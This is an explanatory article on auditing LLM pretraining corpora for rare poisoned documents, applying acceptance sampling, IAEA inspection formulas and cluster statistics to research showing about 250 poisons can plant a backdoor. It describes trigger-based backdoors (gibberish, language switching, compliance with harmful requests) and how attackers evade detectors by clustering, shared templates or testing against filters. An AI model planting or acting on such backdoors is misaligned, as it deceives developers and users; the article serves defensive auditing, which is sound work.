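# Finding Rare Poisoned Documents in Training Corpora by Sampling and Pooled Testing

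## How a few hundred documents can poison a model trained on billions

Data poisoning means deliberately inserting harmful or misleading examples into the data a machine-learning system learns from. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text on the public web. A developer gathers web pages, books and code into a corpus, the full collection of documents used for pretraining. During pretraining, the long first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The developer then teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse dangerous ones in a much shorter stage called post-training.

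Nobody reads a whole training corpus, and much of it comes from strangers. Anthropic points out that personal sites and blog posts can end up in it. A poison is a document that someone put into the corpus to make the trained model misbehave. The aim is often a backdoor, which is misbehaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger, such as a string of characters, a topic or a situation.

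A model might answer cooking questions in plain English but switch to rhyming couplets whenever a question contains the nonsense phrase "velvet barometer", because its training corpus contained a few hundred pages in which verse followed that phrase. The pages are the poisons, the phrase is the trigger, and the switch to verse is the backdoor. A tester who never types the phrase won't discover the backdoor, which is a good reason to search the corpus for the pages.

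Other fields have long searched for rare defects. Factories inspect a random sample of each batch, and laboratories combine many blood samples into one test. Whether these methods can find poisoned documents in a corpus depends most on how many it contains.

### From a percentage to a count

Researchers used to describe the strength of a poisoning attack as a share of the training data. Earlier pretraining experiments let the attacker poison 0.1% of the corpus, which would be 10 million documents in a corpus of 10 billion. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a share is the right measure.

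The team pretrained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio known as Chinchilla-optimal. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions. With eight pairings of model and corpus, three poison counts and three random seeds (repeat runs that differ only in chance), they trained 72 models in total.

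The crude backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. To an auditor, each poison would have looked like ordinary text that breaks off into an odd string and then a long run of random tokens. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is low for fluent text and high for gibberish. They ran 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and counted a rise in perplexity of more than 50 as a successful attack.

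With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every model size, but with 250, the rise exceeded 200 at every size by the end of training. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, a share more than twenty times smaller.

The "near-constant" result still varied somewhat between models. In the charts that Anthropic published, 250 poisons raised the smallest model's perplexity by about 240 by the end of training, while the rise in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models reached 400 to 500. With 500 poisons, the four sizes finished much closer together. Perplexity began to climb, a sign that the backdoor was taking hold, after about 100 to 125 poisons in the two largest models and 150 to 250 in the smallest. The runs with 100 poisons may therefore have fallen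 only a little short of the number needed.

### Other mixtures, other behaviours

To test whether the result held for attacks that don't produce gibberish, Souly and colleagues resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters and published intermediate checkpoints, using poisons that made it switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the number of poisons in each poisoned batch and how often those batches appeared, for overall poisoning rates between 0.1% and 5%. Runs that had processed the same number of poisons had similar attack success rates, regardless of the poisoning rate. However, when poisoned batches were dense with poisons, the attack needed more poisons in total. The team suspects that the attack requires a certain number of successive updates on poisoned text, and a dense batch uses many poisons in a single update.

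They also started the poisoning at three points in Pythia's training, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches. The amount of clean text the model had already trained on made no visible difference, and about four fully poisoned batches were enough each time. But each batch held 1,024 sequences, so four batches contained about 4,000 poisoned sequences, far more than 250. The number of poisoned examples needed can stay the same across corpus sizes and still depend on the behaviour being taught and how the poison is mixed into the training data.

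The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. Here the backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. When the backdoor was the switch to German and the model was GPT-3.5-turbo, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. When the team fitted curves to the fine-tuning results, the number of poisoned examples required grew roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size, which is nearly flat. The team warns that the form of the fitted curve depends heavily on which mathematical operations the fitting program may use.

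Clean text may fail to cancel the poison's effect partly because larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) solved a simplified case exactly. If the poisoned share falls a hundredfold, the trigger must be ten times as strong in a model with fixed internal features, but only about three times as strong in a model that learns its own. Learning features therefore reduces the effect of dilution but doesn't eliminate it, so it can't be the whole explanation.

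Clean data can even help the attack. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned a model on 600 requests from a user named Michael, each answered with an obsolete bird name from an 1838 book. Afterwards, 8.1% of its replies to Michael on unrelated questions had a 19th-century manner. When they added 20,000 requests from other users, answered with bird names still in use, the figure rose to 71.9%. On their account, without the clean examples for contrast, nothing ties the old-fashioned manner to Michael in particular. The effect required clean data that closely resembled the poison and, in a related experiment, a minimum number of poisoned examples. Although this is a fine-tuning result, it is evidence against assuming that clean text simply dilutes the poison.

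### How far the figure of 250 reaches

The main experiments stop at 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens, and they test a behaviour that is easy to plant and measure. Anthropic calls it unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours such as writing insecure code. Later work suggests that the number of poisoned documents needed depends on the behaviour. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports backdoors that survived the training of a command-line agent, but single runs with 250 documents failed at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. In the fine-tuning runs in *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, and no backdoor worked with fewer than 750.

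The other large gap is post-training, which Souly and colleagues did not apply to their gibberish models. In an appendix, they fine-tuned models with the language-switching backdoor on German questions with English answers, and the attack's success rate fell almost to zero in Pythia and below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo. This test favoured the defender, because the examples corrected the exact behaviour the poison had planted, and a real developer would not know what to correct. Evidence is mixed on whether post-training works better on larger models. *Agentic Backdoors* reports stronger backdoors in larger models after post-training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measured a shift in a model's preferences with no trigger involved. It found that fine-tuning left about 40% of the effect in a 65-million-parameter model and under 15% in models of 709 million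 and 1.3 billion parameters.

So 250 is best read as a low number of documents shown to be enough for a simple attack. It is a hard but reasonable target for an auditor, because a method that can find 250 poisoned documents will generally find 2,500 more easily.

### The reference case

To compare methods it helps to fix one set of numbers. The reference case is a corpus of 10 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each, 10 trillion tokens in all, of which 250 documents are poisons. Prevalence is the share of documents that are poisons:

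250 / 10,000,000,000 = 0.000000025, or 2.5 in 100 million.

That is one poisoned document in every 40 million. A person reading one document every ten seconds, without stopping, would find a poisoned one about every thirteen years.

The reference case's corpus size is realistic, perhaps a little small. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model, describes a pool of 252.6 billion web documents, of which 38.7 billion remained after heuristic and language filters. The assumption of 250 poisoned documents is riskier, because the reference case applies it to a corpus about 38 times larger than any in which Souly and colleagues tested it.

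If an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents rather than a fixed share of the corpus, their prevalence falls as corpora grow. The last column of the table gives this prevalence for several models, calculated from their training sizes, assuming 250 poisoned documents and 1,000 tokens per document. The training sizes for Pythia, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 come from *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), Motif 3's comes from its technical report, *Motif 3* (2026), and DeepSeek V4 Pro's comes from The Decoder, a news site. The calculated prevalence is not evidence of whether any of these corpora contains poison.

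| Model | Training tokens | Prevalence with 250 poisons |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 300 billion | 1 in 1.2 million |
| Reference case | 10 trillion | 1 in 40 million |
| Motif 3 | 12.5 trillion | 1 in 50 million |
| Llama 3 | 15.6 trillion | 1 in 62 million |
| Qwen2.5 | 18 trillion | 1 in 72 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33 trillion | 1 in 132 million |

Under the older assumption that 0.1% of documents are poisoned, an auditor's job would be easy, because a random sample of 3,000 documents would contain three poisoned ones on average. In the reference case, a sample of that size contains 0.000075 on average.

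### How to score an audit

Anthropic describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must commit to the poisoned documents first and the defender can then inspect the corpus. How much this helps the defender depends on how well the inspection detects those documents.

A detector is the person, rule, classifier (a small program that sorts documents into classes) or language model that judges whether a document is poisoned. Its sensitivity is the probability that it flags a poisoned document it inspects, and its false-positive rate is the same probability for a clean document. A full scan runs the detector on every document. Other audits inspect only a share of the corpus, called the sampling fraction. Some audits group documents into pools and run a single test on each pool. The detection probability is the probability that the audit as a whole flags at least one poisoned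 document.

In a toy corpus of 1,000 documents with 4 poisons, a full scan by a detector with 75% sensitivity and a 2% false-positive rate flags 3 poisons on average, along with about 20 clean documents. The probability of flagging at least one poison is 1 − 0.25⁴, or 99.6%. If the auditor instead inspects each document with a probability of 50%, each poison has a 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 chance of being flagged, and the probability of flagging at least one falls to 1 − 0.625⁴, about 85%. Both figures assume that misses are independent, so missing one poison doesn't make the detector more likely to miss another. If all four poisons share a feature that causes the detector to miss them, a full scan can miss them all, and the 99.6% figure is far too high.

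### Three goals of an audit

The most modest goal is to learn that the corpus contains poison. One correctly flagged document is enough, provided someone recognises that the flag is correct. The developer can then delay training and investigate the source. Detection probability measures success only at this goal.

Identifying which documents are poisons is much harder than detecting that some are present. In the toy corpus, a full scan almost always catches at least one poison, but it catches all four only 32% of the time (0.75⁴). The gap is wider in the reference case, which has 250 poisons. Even with 99% sensitivity and independent misses, a full scan has only about an 8% chance of flagging them all (0.99²⁵⁰).

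A developer may not need to find every poison, though. If the attack fails below some number of poisons, the developer only has to remove enough to get below that number. Souly and colleagues found that their gibberish backdoor worked with 250 poisons and failed with 100, so removing 150 of the 250 should be enough to stop it. A full scan with a sensitivity of 70% would leave about 75 poisons on average, and would leave more than 100 in fewer than one in a thousand audits, again if misses are independent. An attacker can respond by planting more. If the corpus contains 1,000 poisons, the developer has to remove 90% of them to get down to 100. The safe number is also unknown for any behaviour that hasn't been tested.

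Light sampling can find a single poison, but removing many of them requires far more inspection. An auditor who inspects a random 1% of the documents will find about 1% of the poisons at best, or two or three of the 250. To remove 150 by random inspection alone, the auditor would have to examine about 60% of the corpus, even with a perfect detector. Less inspection could be enough if the first poison found leads the auditor to the rest.

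## How many documents a random sample must contain

An auditor who only wants to learn whether a corpus contains poison can start by inspecting a random sample. Factories faced the same problem with defective parts. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, Dodge and Romig (1929), two engineers working on telephone equipment, used probability theory to protect buyers from bad batches at the lowest inspection cost. Their approach became known as acceptance sampling. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, in a handbook from the US standards institute NIST, uses the example of wartime bullet testing. Testing every bullet would have left none to ship, but shipping them untested would have risked failures in battle.

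### Acceptance sampling step by step

*Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) defines a lot as a collection of pieces from a common source, offered for inspection at one time. In a corpus audit, the lot is the corpus and the defective pieces are the poisoned documents. The inspector draws a random sample of n pieces, examines each one and counts the defective pieces. If the count is no higher than the acceptance number, c, the inspector accepts the lot. Otherwise, under Dodge and Romig's procedure, the inspector examines every remaining piece and replaces the defective ones.

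A sampling plan consists of a sample size n and an acceptance number c. Its operating characteristic curve shows the probability of accepting a lot at each possible defect rate. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* works through a plan with n = 52 and c = 3, which accepts a lot with 1% defects 99.8% of the time, one with 5% defects 74% of the time and one with 10% defects 22% of the time.

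A statistician usually designs a plan by fixing two points on this curve. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* defines both points. The acceptable quality level is the baseline share of defects that the producer's goods should meet, and the producer's risk is the probability that the plan rejects a lot of that quality. The lot tolerance percent defective is a much higher share that the buyer finds unacceptable, and the consumer's risk is the probability that the plan accepts a lot that bad. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives standard values of 5% for the producer's risk and 10% for the consumer's risk.

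Sampling plans that give the buyer the same protection can require very different amounts of inspection. Dodge and Romig consider a lot of 1,000 pieces, with a tolerance of 3% defects and a consumer's risk of 10%. A sample of 75 with no defects allowed meets these requirements, and so does a sample of 170 with two allowed. But ordinary lots in their example have 0.45% defects, and the smaller sample would reject 29% of them, and every rejected lot must be inspected in full. As a result, the plan with the smaller sample requires inspecting an average of 340 pieces per lot, compared with 205 for the larger.

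One confirmed poisoned document is enough to justify delaying training, so the natural acceptance number for a corpus audit is zero. With a perfect detector, the producer's risk is then also zero, but a real detector also flags clean documents.

### The published plans stop far too early

Dodge and Romig's tables for protecting individual lots cover tolerances from 0.5% to 10% and lots of up to 100,000 pieces. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes modern equivalents in *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes*. The first part (2026) covers a continuing series of lots from one producer and one production process, a description that hardly fits text collected from the whole web. The second part (2020) covers isolated lots and is a better match.

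The strictest plan in that second part protects against a defect rate of 0.05%. For any lot of more than 500,000 items, it requires a sample of 4,601 and an acceptance number of zero. In a corpus of 10 billion documents, a 0.05% rate would mean 5 million poisoned documents, and the plan would reject such a corpus about 90% of the time. If only 250 documents were poisoned, the same sample would contain at least one of them in about 1 of every 8,700 audits. The plan in NIST's example is even less likely to detect them. It rejects a lot only if at least four of the 52 sampled items are defective, which has a probability of about 1 in 10²⁵ in the reference case.

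These plans work well for the defect rates they were designed for. To find the sample size the reference case needs, an auditor has to use the probability calculation the plans are based on.

### The zero-acceptance formula

Let the corpus contain N documents, k of them poisons, and let the auditor inspect n documents chosen at random without repeats. The number of poisons in the sample follows the hypergeometric distribution, the standard description of drawing without replacement. The probability that the sample contains none is

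P(miss) = C(N − k, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The top line counts the samples that consist only of clean documents, and the bottom line counts all possible samples.

A simpler form comes from considering the poisons one at a time. The first poison lies outside the sample with probability (N − n)/N, which is 1 − f, where f = n/N is the sampling fraction. If it does, the second lies outside with probability (N − n − 1)/(N − 1), which is very slightly lower because the first poison has taken up one of the places outside the sample. The same reasoning gives a factor for each of the k poisons. When k is small compared with the number of documents left uninspected, all the factors are nearly equal, so

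P(miss) ≈ (1 − f)^k.

If the auditor will tolerate a probability β of missing every poison, the required sampling fraction is

f = 1 − β^(1/k).

Suppose an auditor inspects 500 documents from the toy corpus of 1,000 documents and 4 poisons, using a perfect detector. The approximation gives a probability of 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, of missing all four poisons, while the exact hypergeometric probability is 6.21%. The approximation always overstates the chance of a miss, so it doesn't exaggerate how well an audit works.

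In the reference case, k is 250, so with β = 0.05, f = 1 − 0.05^(1/250) = 0.0119. The auditor must inspect 1.19% of the corpus, or 119 million documents, for a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned document. At ten seconds per document, a person would need about 38 years. The sample would contain 119 billion tokens, nearly half as many as the largest corpus in Souly and colleagues' experiments contained.

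Even samples that seem large rarely contain a poisoned document. A sample of 10,000 documents has a 1 in 4,000 chance of containing one, and a sample of a million has a 2.5% chance.

The next table gives the required sampling fraction for three numbers of poisoned documents, with the sample size in brackets, assuming a corpus of 10 billion documents and a perfect detector.

| Poisons | 50% detection | 95% detection | 99% detection |
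|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.69% (69 million) | 2.95% (295 million) | 4.50% (450 million) |
| 250 | 0.28% (28 million) | 1.19% (119 million) | 1.83% (183 million) |
| 2,500 | 0.028% (2.8 million) | 0.12% (12 million) | 0.18% (18 million) |

Raising the detection probability from 95% to 99% requires a sample only about 50% larger. The number of poisoned documents matters more, because having ten times as many reduces the required sample to about a tenth of its size.

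### Why the sample grows with the corpus

These figures may seem strange to readers familiar with opinion polls, because a poll of a large country needs hardly more people than a poll of a small one. Similarly, in the ISO plans, the required sample for a defect rate of 0.05% rises from 3,690 for a lot of up to 10,000 items to 4,535 for a lot of up to 150,000, and then barely changes.

If defects make up a fixed share p of the lot, their number, k = pN, grows with the lot. The miss probability (1 − n/N)^(pN) is then close to e^(−np), where e is about 2.718, so it depends only on the sample size n and the defect rate p. But if k stays fixed, the miss probability is close to e^(−kn/N), and the sample must grow in proportion to N to keep that probability constant.

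With 250 poisoned documents, a 95% chance of detection requires sampling 1.19% of the corpus, whatever its size. The table below compares this with the older assumption that 0.1% of documents are poisoned. The figures are for documents of 1,000 tokens and, again, a perfect detector.

| Corpus | Documents | Sample if 0.1% are poisons | Sample if 250 are poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest in the experiments by Souly and colleagues | 6 million | about 3,000 | 71,000 |
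| Largest in those experiments | 260 million | about 3,000 | 3.1 million |
| Reference case | 10 billion | about 3,000 | 119 million |
| Size of DeepSeek V4 Pro's corpus | 33 billion | about 3,000 | 393 million |

For an auditor who samples, the main consequence of a near-constant poison count is that doubling the corpus doubles the number of documents to inspect for the same protection, while the attacker's task stays about the same size. If the required number of poisons turned out to rise with corpus size, sampling would be easier than the last column suggests.

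### The same formula in nuclear inspection and auditing

Nuclear inspectors already look for a fixed number of defects. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. A diverter needs a certain quantity of material, regardless of the size of the store it comes from. The agency's safeguards manual, IAEA (1982), divides this goal quantity by the amount of material in each item to get the number of items a diverter would have to empty. This number corresponds to k in the formula above.

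In one of the manual's examples, a plant holds 12,000 items with 20 kilograms of uranium each, and the inspectors want a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 1,500 kilograms. A diverter would have to empty 75 items to take that much, so the inspectors must check 470, or 3.9% of the total. Another store holds 360 items of plutonium-bearing powder, and about 21 of them contain the goal quantity of 8 kilograms, so the inspectors must check 48, or 13%. The smaller store needs a larger sampling fraction because a diverter would have to empty fewer items to reach the goal quantity.

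Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, checked the IAEA's formula against the exact hypergeometric calculation. They found that the formula overstates the required sample by at most three items in any case relevant to safeguards. A more precise version in the IAEA manual would reduce the reference case's sample of 119 million documents by only one or two.

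The manual also considers an opponent who plans around the inspection. It divides a plant into seven groups of items, sets a sample size for each group with the formula, and tries three ways of spreading the theft of 1,500 kilograms across them. The chance of missing the theft in any one group is often high, but the chance of missing it in all of them stays between 4.3% and 4.9%. Treating the inspection as a game between diverter and inspector leads to almost the same sample sizes. Similarly, an attacker can't escape a uniformly random sample of a corpus by choosing where to put the poisons, but can still use fewer of them or make them harder to recognise.

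Financial auditors use a related method called discovery sampling. AccountingTools' *Discovery sampling definition* recommends it when an auditor expects an error or fraud to be very rare and wants to know whether the records contain any. The auditor chooses a confidence level and the lowest error rate that would be unacceptable. If the sample contains no errors, the auditor concludes that the true rate is below that limit.

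Because the limit is a rate, discovery sampling can miss a fraud that involves only a few entries. Suppose a ledger has a million entries and the auditor sets the limit at 1%. A sample of about 300 entries is enough for 95% confidence, but if five entries are fraudulent, the sample has a 0.15% chance of including one. This problem doesn't arise in small populations because the auditor can inspect much of the population. In an example from ISO's standard for isolated lots, an auditor checks 38 of a steel retailer's 125 supplier accounts, about 30%, and accepts the books only if the sample contains no misstatement.

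### When the number of poisons is uncertain

IAEA inspectors don't know k exactly either. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines cases where items hold different amounts of material, which makes the number a diverter must empty uncertain. A corpus auditor has a similar problem, because the number of poisoned documents an attack needs depends on the behaviour it plants, and an attacker may add more than the attack needs.

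An auditor who wants a guarantee has to set the sample size for the smallest number of poisons that could do harm, not for the average number expected. Suppose a corpus is equally likely to contain 100 or 400 poisons, which is 250 on average. If there were exactly 250, a sample of 1.19% of the corpus would miss them all 5% of the time. But the same sample misses all 100 about 30% of the time and all 400 less than 1% of the time, so the overall miss probability is 15.5%, about three times what the auditor planned for. The lower risk with 400 poisons doesn't offset the higher risk with 100.

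### Detectors that miss poisons

All the figures so far assume that the detector recognises every poison it inspects. Dodge and Romig assume the same of factory inspection, which in their theory "never overlooks a defect". If the detector has sensitivity s and its misses are independent, each poison has a probability of fs of being flagged, as in the toy corpus, and the detection probability becomes

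1 − (1 − fs)^k,

and the required sampling fraction is the earlier one divided by s. A detector with 70% sensitivity raises the reference sample from 119 million documents to 170 million. At 10% sensitivity, the auditor needs 1.19 billion.

Only the product of f and s appears in the formula, so an auditor can make up for a lower value of one by raising the other. A perfect detector applied to 1.19% of the corpus has the same detection probability as a detector with 1.19% sensitivity applied to every document. A classifier that misses most poisoned documents but can run on the whole corpus could therefore be more useful than a careful reader who can only inspect a small sample.

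This trade depends heavily on the assumption that misses are independent. *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination* (Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann) extends the safeguards formula to instruments that can miss a defect in the sample. Its main method makes the more cautious assumption that instrument errors are systematic, in which case a larger sample raises the chance of detection only up to a limit set by the instrument. Similarly, even a full scan of a corpus can miss every poisoned document if they all share a feature that the detector fails to catch.

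Safeguards inspectors deal with weak instruments partly by checking many items with a crude test and fewer with a more accurate one. In the IAEA's uranium example, the crude test may miss an item that has lost up to 20% of its contents. A diverter who takes no more than that from each item has to tamper with at least 375 items instead of 75, so the inspectors need only 96 accurate measurements to have a 95% chance of finding a tampered item.

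A uranium thief who takes less from each item must take from more items to reach the same total, but no such rule links the subtlety of a poison to the number of documents an attack requires. If subtler poisons did have to be more numerous, the same arithmetic would apply to a corpus. For example, if an attack needed 2,500 inconspicuous documents, the auditor could inspect 12 million documents closely instead of 119 million.

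### What a sample without any finds means

Most audits will presumably find nothing, and the auditor then has to decide how reassuring that is. If a share p of the documents are poisons, a perfect detector finds none in a sample of n with probability of about (1 − p)^n. That probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after n inspections with no finds, the 95% upper limit on the prevalence is roughly 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

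If an auditor samples a million documents and finds no poison, the upper limit on the poisoning rate is 3 in a million. In a corpus of 10 billion documents, that allows for up to 30,000 poisoned documents, 120 times as many as in the reference case. To lower the limit to 250, the auditor must sample about 120 million documents without finding a poisoned one. This is close to the earlier figure of 119 million; the rule of three gives a slightly higher number because it ignores that the sample uses up part of the corpus.

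If the detector catches only a fraction s of poisoned documents, the limit becomes 3/(ns), again assuming that misses are independent. At 70% sensitivity, the limit from the million-document sample would be about 43,000 poisoned documents in the corpus.

The 95% means that if the corpus contained as many poisoned documents as the limit, an audit of this size would have found at least one 95% of the time. It is not the probability that the corpus contains fewer than the limit. That probability also depends on how likely an attack was in the first place, which the auditor can't learn from the sample alone.

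### Stopping at the first find

An auditor can decide how many documents to sample during the inspection. In what NIST calls a sequential plan, the inspector examines one item at a time and decides after each whether to accept the lot, reject it or continue. If one poisoned document is enough to reject a corpus, the auditor can inspect documents in random order and stop at the first poisoned one.

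If the search goes through the documents in random order, the 250 poisoned documents divide the clean ones into 251 stretches with the same average length, so the first poisoned document turns up after about 10 billion / 251, or 40 million, documents on average. Half of all searches end within 28 million documents, and one in twenty takes more than 119 million. If each poisoned document has an independent 70% chance of being detected, the average rises to about 57 million.

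In a clean corpus the search would never find a poison, so the auditor also needs a maximum. With a maximum of 119 million documents, sequential stopping keeps the 95% detection probability and, when there are 250 poisons, cuts the average number of documents inspected by about two thirds, to about 38 million. A clean corpus still requires all 119 million, so a developer whose corpora are usually clean should plan to inspect the full sample every time.

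## When poisons cluster, share a template or avoid the auditor

The sampling formulas assume that every document is equally likely to enter the sample and that the detector's misses are independent. Both assumptions can fail in a real audit. All 250 poisons might be on one website or follow one pattern, and an attacker who knows how the auditor works might put them in the source that gets the least inspection.

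### Poisons on one website

In a simple random sample, every possible set of n documents is equally likely, so the miss probability depends on the number of poisons, not their positions. It is the same whether 250 poisons are on one website or spread across 250. This holds only if the attacker can't predict the sample, so the auditor should freeze the corpus before drawing the random numbers.

Reading a few complete files is easier than picking single documents out of all of them, but the guarantee no longer holds if the auditor samples whole websites or files. Suppose the auditor chooses 1.19% of websites at random and inspects every document on them. If each poison is on a different site, the audit has the usual 95% chance of finding at least one. If all 250 are on one site, that chance is only 1.19%. The audit finds about three poisons on average in both cases, but in the second it finds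 either all 250 or none. If the poisons are spread over 10 sites, the auditor would have to inspect 26% of all sites for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, a term that the statistician Leslie Kish coined in 1965. It is the variance of an estimate under the sampling design actually used, divided by its variance under a simple random sample of the same size. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For a sample of equal clusters, the design effect is

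1 + (b − 1)ρ,

where b is the number of units inspected in each chosen cluster and ρ, the intra-class correlation, measures how alike the units in a cluster are. For household surveys, Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, a chapter of a United Nations survey handbook, put ρ near zero for age and sex. It can be high for access to a village clinic, which everyone in a village either has or lacks.

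Poisons on a single site resemble the clinic. Suppose the reference case's corpus consists of 10 million websites with 1,000 documents each, and one site holds all 250 poisons. Then ρ is about 0.249, and inspecting whole sites has a design effect of 1 + 999 × 0.249, or about 250. The 119 million documents inspected are equivalent to only 476,000 documents drawn one by one. A simple random sample of that size has a 1.2% chance of containing a poison, which matches the direct calculation. If the poisons come in equal groups, the design effect is roughly the number of poisons per affected site, regardless of site size.

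The remedy is to take a few documents from every site. Taking 12 documents from each of the 10 million sites gives the auditor a 97% chance of catching at least one of the 250 poisons on the bad site, slightly higher than with a simple random sample of the same size.

Clusters of unwanted text occur on the web. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced the output of tools that some website owners use against AI crawlers. Some are tarpits, which trap a crawler in endless generated pages, and one is a service that supplies text and code with deliberate errors. In six monthly archives of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, the team found 564 distinct documents from three web addresses, 495 of them from a single tarpit. Another 4,353 came from two more hosts, both run by one developer. The team didn't test whether this material harms a model.

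Clusters in a web archive don't always survive into the training corpus. Two of the 2025 archives held 36 pages from the same tarpit. Zhang and colleagues searched the 443 million documents that FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset, had kept from those archives and found one such page. Host names don't reliably identify clusters either, since many websites can serve text from the same generator.

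### Poisons with a shared template

Random sampling can't fix misses that the poisons share, because the problem lies in the detector. Suppose all 250 poisons follow one template, such as the same layout or the same kind of odd text, and the detector recognises half of all templates. It then flags either every poison it inspects or none. Its sensitivity is 50% on average, but the detection probability is

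0.5 × [1 − (1 − f)²⁵⁰],

which can't exceed 50% even in a full scan. If misses were independent at the same sensitivity, a sample of 2.4% of the corpus would give a 95% chance of detection.

The cap rises quickly if the attacker uses several templates. The table assumes that the 250 poisons are split equally among the templates and that the detector has an independent 50% chance of recognising each template.

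| Templates | Poisons per template | Detection probability in a full scan | Sampling fraction for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 50% | impossible |
| 2 | 125 | 75% | impossible |
| 5 | 50 | 97% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 25 | 99.9% | 2.9% |
| 250 | 1 | almost 100% | 2.4% |

Real detectors can come close to the all-or-nothing case. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested several filters against 19 poisoning attacks on models that learn from images paired with text. One filter, CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its caption, caught 36.5% of the poisons on average. It caught over 93% in six of the attacks and at most 26% in the other thirteen, including none in two.

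These figures can illustrate the reference case, although the data are of a different kind. An auditor who took 36.5% as the sensitivity and assumed independent misses would calculate that inspecting 3.3% of the corpus gives a 95% chance of detection. If the attack were equally likely to be any of the 19, and misses were independent within each attack, the actual chance would be about 60%. A full scan would raise it only to 89%, because the filter never catches two of the attacks.

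TraceGuard, the team's own method, combines several signs, such as repeated phrases and captions that don't fit similar images. It caught at least 90% of the poisons in each of the 19 attacks. But when the team varied the share of poisoned data for one attack, TraceGuard missed the poisons at all four tested rates below 5%. The rate in the reference case is 0.0000025%.

Data processing can also remove one kind of poison much more often than another. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Victoria Graf and colleagues rewrote documents containing several kinds of poison this way. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of the documents, while claims that one company was better than another survived in 65%. A developer who tested the rewriting only on random characters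 would greatly overestimate its protection.

Adding a second detector helps only if it recognises templates that the first one misses. Two detectors that each recognise half of all templates would together recognise 75% if their misses were independent. If the second recognises only a fifth of what the first misses, the total is 60%. Language models are likely to miss some of the same templates. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and found more agreement between accurate models and between models from the same developer. Two accurate models from the same developer are therefore a poor pair.

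Shared gaps also distort estimates of how many poisons remain. A standard estimate of a hidden total multiplies the counts from two searches and divides by the number of items that both found. Suppose two detectors recognise only the same 125 of the 250 poisons. Each flags 100 of those, with 80 in common. The formula gives 100 × 100 / 80 = 125 poisons in total. The detectors have found 120 between them, so the auditor concludes that five remain, when the true number is 130. As *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, estimators that assume independent errors fail when models share errors.

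The 50% cap assumes that the attacker chose a template without knowing which ones the detector recognises. An attacker who can test documents against the detector can choose one it misses, and the cap falls to zero. When Li and colleagues let attackers who knew TraceGuard adapt their poisons, the share it caught in one attack fell from 100% to 13%, and the attack's success rate after filtering rose from under 2% to 16%. Adapting the poisons can also weaken the attack itself, though an auditor can't rely on this. In another attack, adaptation cut the share caught to 1%, but the success rate without any filtering fell from 87% to 8%.

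### Looking harder where the risk is higher

So far the auditor has treated all documents alike. In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the corpus into groups (strata) and draws a separate random sample from each. Sampling the same fraction of every stratum works at least about as well as simple random sampling. In risk-weighted sampling, the auditor samples a larger fraction of the documents in each stratum they consider more dangerous.

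Weighting reduces precision if the strata turn out to be alike. Kalton and colleagues describe a country with 80% of its people in one region and 20% in the other. A survey that interviews 1,000 people in each region has a design effect of 1.36 for the national average, so its 2,000 interviews are about as precise as 1,470 from a simple random sample. To benefit from weighting, the auditor needs evidence about where poison is likely to enter.

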